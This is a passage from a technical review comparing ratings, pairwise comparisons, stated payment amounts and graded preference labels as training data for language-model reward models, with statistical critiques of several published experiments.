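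Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they worry that the same 75% could come from an irrelevant feature, such as the order of the answers, and that the usual models of random choice don't distinguish the two cases. They also reject inattention as a full explanation, because inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

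Responses that reflect no preference would affect comparisons and ratings differently. If a fifth of all comparisons are random and the rest favour A over B 95% of the time, A's share falls to 86%, and the Bradley-Terry difference shrinks by 38%, from 2.9 to 1.8. If the rest favour A only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks by 20%. Random choices therefore make strong preferences look more like weak ones. The same proportion of random ratings shrinks every gap between average ratings by 20%, so their relative sizes stay the same.

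That advantage disappears if the random responses are concentrated on certain prompts. If annotators have no preference between two chatbot greetings, their comparisons split evenly, and the reward model correctly learns that the greetings are equally good. Random ratings, however, would give a good greeting an average near 50 and make it look worse than a mediocre answer to another prompt.

To find out how common such responses are, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that judging one annotator's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, so the annotator must judge roughly 200 to 400 items, but PRISM participants each rated only about 21 opening answers. Repeats also can't detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong standard, such as always preferring the longer answer. Nor can they detect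 that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "comforting", if each is consistent. To tell ambivalence from the absence of a preference, a developer could let annotators answer "no preference" or "it depends", and ask those who change their verdict which considerations led to each one.

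## What reward models trained on each format learn

Regressions on released datasets estimate which attributes annotators reward, but a reward model trained on the same judgements may learn to reward different attributes. Researchers test how much the format matters by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then checking which answers each model scores higher.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

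In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings, using squared error, and another on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Both started from Alpaca-7B. They had too few human judgements for training, so they used GPT-3.5 to generate 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons of Alpaca-7B's answers. They then had Alpaca generate 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer. Crowdworkers compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win.

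| Alpaca's answer | Win rate when people compared | Gain over a random answer when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9% | – | – |
| Favourite of the rating-trained model | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Favourite of the comparison-trained model | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The comparison-trained model was 5.9 points ahead of the rating-trained model when people compared answers and 0.7 points behind when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in that format. Ties can't easily explain the reversal, because they pull win rates towards 50%, which should have reduced both models' gains.

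The human results are only weak evidence for this conclusion. With 553 prompts, the 5.9-point gap is about two standard errors. The change from 5.9 points ahead to 0.7 behind is 6.6 points, and its standard error is about 4 if the judgements are independent.

The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one of these tests, the researchers started from a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, and converted the ratings into comparisons so they could train on both kinds of data with the same loss. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

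| Training data and loss | GPT-3.5 rated the answers | GPT-3.5 compared the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted to comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 46% | 45% |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 42.0% | 47.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the data, and each reward model still did better when judged in the format it was trained on, so the squared-error loss is not the whole explanation. But the amount of data also differed, because 57% of the converted pairs were ties, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't use. GPT-3.5 also provided both the training feedback and the evaluation, so a reward model that had learned the quirks of its ratings would do well when GPT-3.5 rated again.

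Best-of-64 selection uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether reward models trained on ratings learn more than those trained on comparisons about how much better one response is than another, or about which prompts the assistant handles badly. Those are the main theoretical reasons for collecting ratings.

### Both formats on the same answers

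The HelpSteer2 data allow a closer comparison of the two formats because NVIDIA collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used these data to compare regression with Bradley-Terry training. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), the two methods performed similarly in models with about 70 billion parameters.

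*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* repeated the comparison across a range of base models and found instead that regression did much better. The size of the base model may matter, but the training data also covered different answers. The preference data left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, while the ratings included those answers. The loss function differed too. The result is useful to a developer choosing between the two complete training setups, but it doesn't show that ratings contain better information about what people value.

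Developers can also train a reward model on both formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did this, and a chatbot trained with its reward model scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, which measures win rates against a fixed GPT-4 model. Combining the formats can therefore work well, but the score doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements of answer pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Annotators put the better answer on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. The instructions explained that at any higher price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. The annotators said that this took 6–10% longer than just picking a winner.

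Whitfill and Slocum cite research on other goods to argue that hypothetical payments like these are not very different from real ones. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would only change the unit, but if annotators exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for example because offering imaginary money for safety feels responsible, the reward model would learn the wrong trade-offs.

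The data have other weaknesses. For some items, annotators stated values not in money but relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Annotators could earn bonuses for agreeing with each other, which encourages them to guess what others would say. Only one person judged each training pair, and on a small shared set the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in two ways. One version used standard DPO, which learned only from which response won each pair. The other used cardinal DPO, which minimised the squared gap between the stated amount and the difference in rewards implied by the model's probabilities. On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO predicted the stated amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than standard DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors should have been similar if the amounts were just noise.

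Cardinal DPO's lower error doesn't show that it learned more about the amounts than ordinary DPO, because only cardinal DPO was trained to minimise this error. Suppose the amounts are pure noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Cardinal DPO would learn to predict about 0, for an error of 1. If ordinary DPO predicted differences of plus or minus 1.1 that were unrelated to the amounts, its error would be 1 + 1.21 = 2.21. Cardinal DPO's error would be 55% lower although neither model had learned anything. A fairer test would compare how strongly each model's predictions correlate with the amounts.

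### Does the Bradley-Terry model imply logistic amounts?

Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the stated amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model. They say the model implies a logistic distribution of amounts, but the amounts in their data are more concentrated around the middle and have thinner tails.

But the Bradley-Terry model restricts the noise within a pair, not the distribution of utility differences across pairs. If the utilities in every pair differed by exactly 1, annotators who followed the model would choose the better answer 73% of the time, and the amounts, if accurate, would all be 1. Adding many pairs of nearly identical answers to a dataset would also make the distribution more peaked, without changing how annotators judge.

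Whitfill and Slocum's plot can't test the assumption about noise because there is only one judgement per training pair, so it is not evidence against Bradley-Terry. Their example of the typo and the dangerous medical advice doesn't depend on the plot and is still a good objection.

### Do the amounts lead to better models?

In the most convincing experiment, annotators compared two models that gave different answers to three prompts. Each annotator picked the better answer to each prompt, stated an amount, and then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether each training method would favour that model.

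If each model always gives the same answer to a prompt, DPO here amounts to a majority vote over the three prompts, and cardinal DPO to adding up the payments. The two methods can therefore select different models, as in the earlier example where one medical correction outweighed two improvements in style.

Cardinal DPO favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that both choices counted as right in 12 of these, presumably because the annotator was indifferent, and that cardinal DPO was right in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs that winners alone don't. The result probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because annotators chose a model just after stating the amounts, and because Whitfill and Slocum expanded this version of the experiment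 after a promising pilot.

When trained on simulated preferences, models using cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than models using DPO. However, the cardinal labels were exact differences in the same reward used to evaluate the models, so this shows the benefit of knowing exactly how much better one response is than another, not the benefit of people's estimates.

The results of full training on the human data are less clear. The first four rows show how often each model favoured the preferred answer in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether their answers differed in substance or style.

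| | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO prioritizes important improvements, while DPO puts too much weight on style. The pattern fits that explanation, but on the full set both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The style category may also have been very small, since its percentages match 6 and 5 successes out of 9.

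The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The table uses β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%. At β = 0.25, both did so in 34%.

On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won almost 55% more contests, but its win rate was only 2.1 percentage points higher, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars. If each model had 500 independent contests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points.

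### Turning "slightly better" into a training signal

Graded comparisons record the strength of a preference in words instead of money. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta had annotators for Llama 3 choose among four strengths of preference, then treated the two strongest as the same and dropped pairs given either of the two weakest.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to keep the grades and propose a fourth, in which the model learns what each grade means:

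| Method | How a grade enters the loss | When training stops pushing the two scores apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Subtracts up to 3 from the score difference | Never |
| Scaled loss | Multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 | Never |
| Soft label | Treats the strongest grade as a 95% vote and the weakest as a 65% vote | At a difference of 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest |
| Learned thresholds | Assigns each grade a range of score differences | Near the middle of the range, except for the strongest grade |

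Multiplying a comparison's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. This gives the pair more weight in training but doesn't specify how far apart the two scores should be. Soft labels do, but the developer has to choose the percentages. The percentages in the table make the target score difference for the strongest grade 4.8 times as large as for the weakest, regardless of what annotators meant by those grades.

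With learned thresholds, the probability that an annotator gives a certain grade or a lower one is

P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(threshold k − score difference)))

Suppose there are five grades, from "B much better" to "A much better", with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, the model assigns a probability of 23% to "A much better", 34% to "A slightly better", 21% to a tie, 16% to "B slightly better" and 6% to "B much better". Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

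This helps with the typo example. If everyone calls the corrected text "slightly better", the plain Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the two scores apart because nobody chose the misspelled version. In the threshold model, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.25, the middle of the "slightly better" range. The difference between the accurate answer and the dangerous medical advice would be larger if annotators called the accurate answer "much better". But the top grade's range has no upper limit, so the model can't separate large improvements from enormous ones if annotators give both the top grade.

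### What the grades add

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on human grades from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The main version of the threshold model had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. Averaged over all 12, it scored 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for scaled losses, 69.1% for fixed margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Its average advantage over the best of those three in each combination was only 0.2 points.

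These results mostly compare different ways of using grades, so they don't show how much the grades themselves add. In one comparison, the threshold model made 282 errors, while a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss made 433. When the threshold model was wrong, it scored the wrong answer an average of 0.5 higher than the right one, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. Part of this smaller gap may come from the scale of the scores, since the threshold method penalises large thresholds, which also discourages large score differences.

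The threshold model predicted the exact grade for 30% of 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 73%. The best reward model trained by the other three methods, with thresholds added after training, predicted 16% of grades exactly, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven grades. Learning the thresholds during training therefore helped the model predict preference strength, though it got most exact grades wrong.

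Liu and colleagues instead base their approach on soft labels. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. If annotators' estimates are right on average, finer grades reduce noise. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, labels limited to 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.16. Allowing 0.5 for a tie can reduce the variance to 0.06, and allowing 0.8 can reduce it to zero.

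Their experiments support this theory. On test data of a different kind from the training data, five grades raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. On data like the training set, accuracy hardly changed. But Liu and colleagues generated the labels from another reward model's scores, so the labels were correct on average by design. People would have to estimate how many others agree with them, which they may do badly.

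Grades defined by vote share would reflect how many people prefer an answer but not how much they care. Nearly everyone would prefer the text without the typo, so an annotator following these instructions should give it the top grade, just like the accurate medical answer. The percentage assigned to each grade also affects the size of the scores. Liu and colleagues' experiments used 80% for the grade below the top, while the conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example of "slightly better". Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to utility differences of 1.39 and 0.41.

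Liu and colleagues also report that including ties improves training, but their results on the unfamiliar data are mixed. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but stayed at about 77% for Llama. When half were ties, both models did slightly worse than with none. Training only on ties failed completely, as expected, because a model can fit them by giving every answer the same score.

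### Testing rewards with edited answers

These accuracy figures don't show which attributes a reward model rewards. Researchers can test this by editing one attribute of an answer and measuring how its score changes. If the short oven answer scores 1.2 and a longer version scores 1.9, the apparent effect of length is 0.7. But whoever lengthened the answer may also have improved the wording, which could account for part of the difference.

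A researcher can reduce this problem by having a language model lengthen the answer and then shorten the long version. If the shortened version scores 1.6, the effect of length is closer to 0.3, since both edited versions have the improved wording. The correction works only if the second edit leaves the other improvements in place.

To isolate the effect of format, researchers would randomly assign people to rate or compare the same answers, then train the same base model on each set of judgements with the same loss. They would also need to match the amount of data or the cost of collecting it. They would then make the same edits to answers and measure how each reward model's scores change. Raw score changes would not be comparable, because a difference of 1 can mean different things in the two models, so the researchers could divide the effect of added length by the effect of correcting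 a factual error for each model. If adding 100 words raised one model's score by 0.4 and a correction raised it by 1.6, the ratio would be 0.25.

None of the training comparisons above isolates the effect of format on length bias in this way. Bansal and colleagues came closest to matching the training methods, but they compared overall win rates. GPT-3.5's labels in that study are only weak evidence about length bias. Answers it rated 2 out of 7 averaged 32 words, while those it rated 5 or higher averaged 47 to 49. In its comparisons, preferred answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones, averaging 49.0 words against 50.2. This pattern is the opposite of what Nowlis and Simonson's distinction would suggest for people. However, Bansal and colleagues saw no clear length bias in either format, and the lengths of labelled answers don't show what the reward models learned.

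Whitfill and Slocum's results on substance and style come closer to testing what the reward models learned. But they compare choices with amounts, and annotators saw both answers in each case, so the results don't cover ratings of one answer at a time.

### Why held-out accuracy can't settle the question

Developers usually test how well a reward model predicts judgements held out of training. This is a good check of whether the model has learned to imitate the annotators, but a poor basis for choosing between formats, because the held-out judgements have the same biases as the training data.

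Suppose 30% of held-out comparisons are between a long wrong answer and a short correct one, and annotators choose the long answer in 60% of them because they miss the error. One reward model always favours the long answer in these pairs, and another always favours the correct one. If both predict 80% of the annotators' other choices, the first has an accuracy of 74% and the second 68%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the model that rewards length.

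Held-out ratings have the same problem. If raters give well-presented answers high scores because they don't notice mistakes, the reward model with the lowest squared error will also score those answers highly. Accuracy on comparisons and error on ratings are also in different units, so a developer can't compare 74% accuracy with an average squared error of 0.5. Converting the ratings into comparisons makes the units match, but Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that which reward model does better may still depend on which format supplied the test judgements.

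Benchmarks with independently checked answers avoid the circularity, since a reward model gets no credit for repeating an annotator's mistake. But benchmarks that only test which of two answers scores higher can't show whether the score differences are the right size. A reward model that treats a typo as ten times as serious as dangerous medical advice could get the same benchmark score as one that does the reverse. Asking people to choose between whole models, as Whitfill and Slocum did with three prompts, can distinguish these two reward models if the prompts force a trade-off between spelling and safety.
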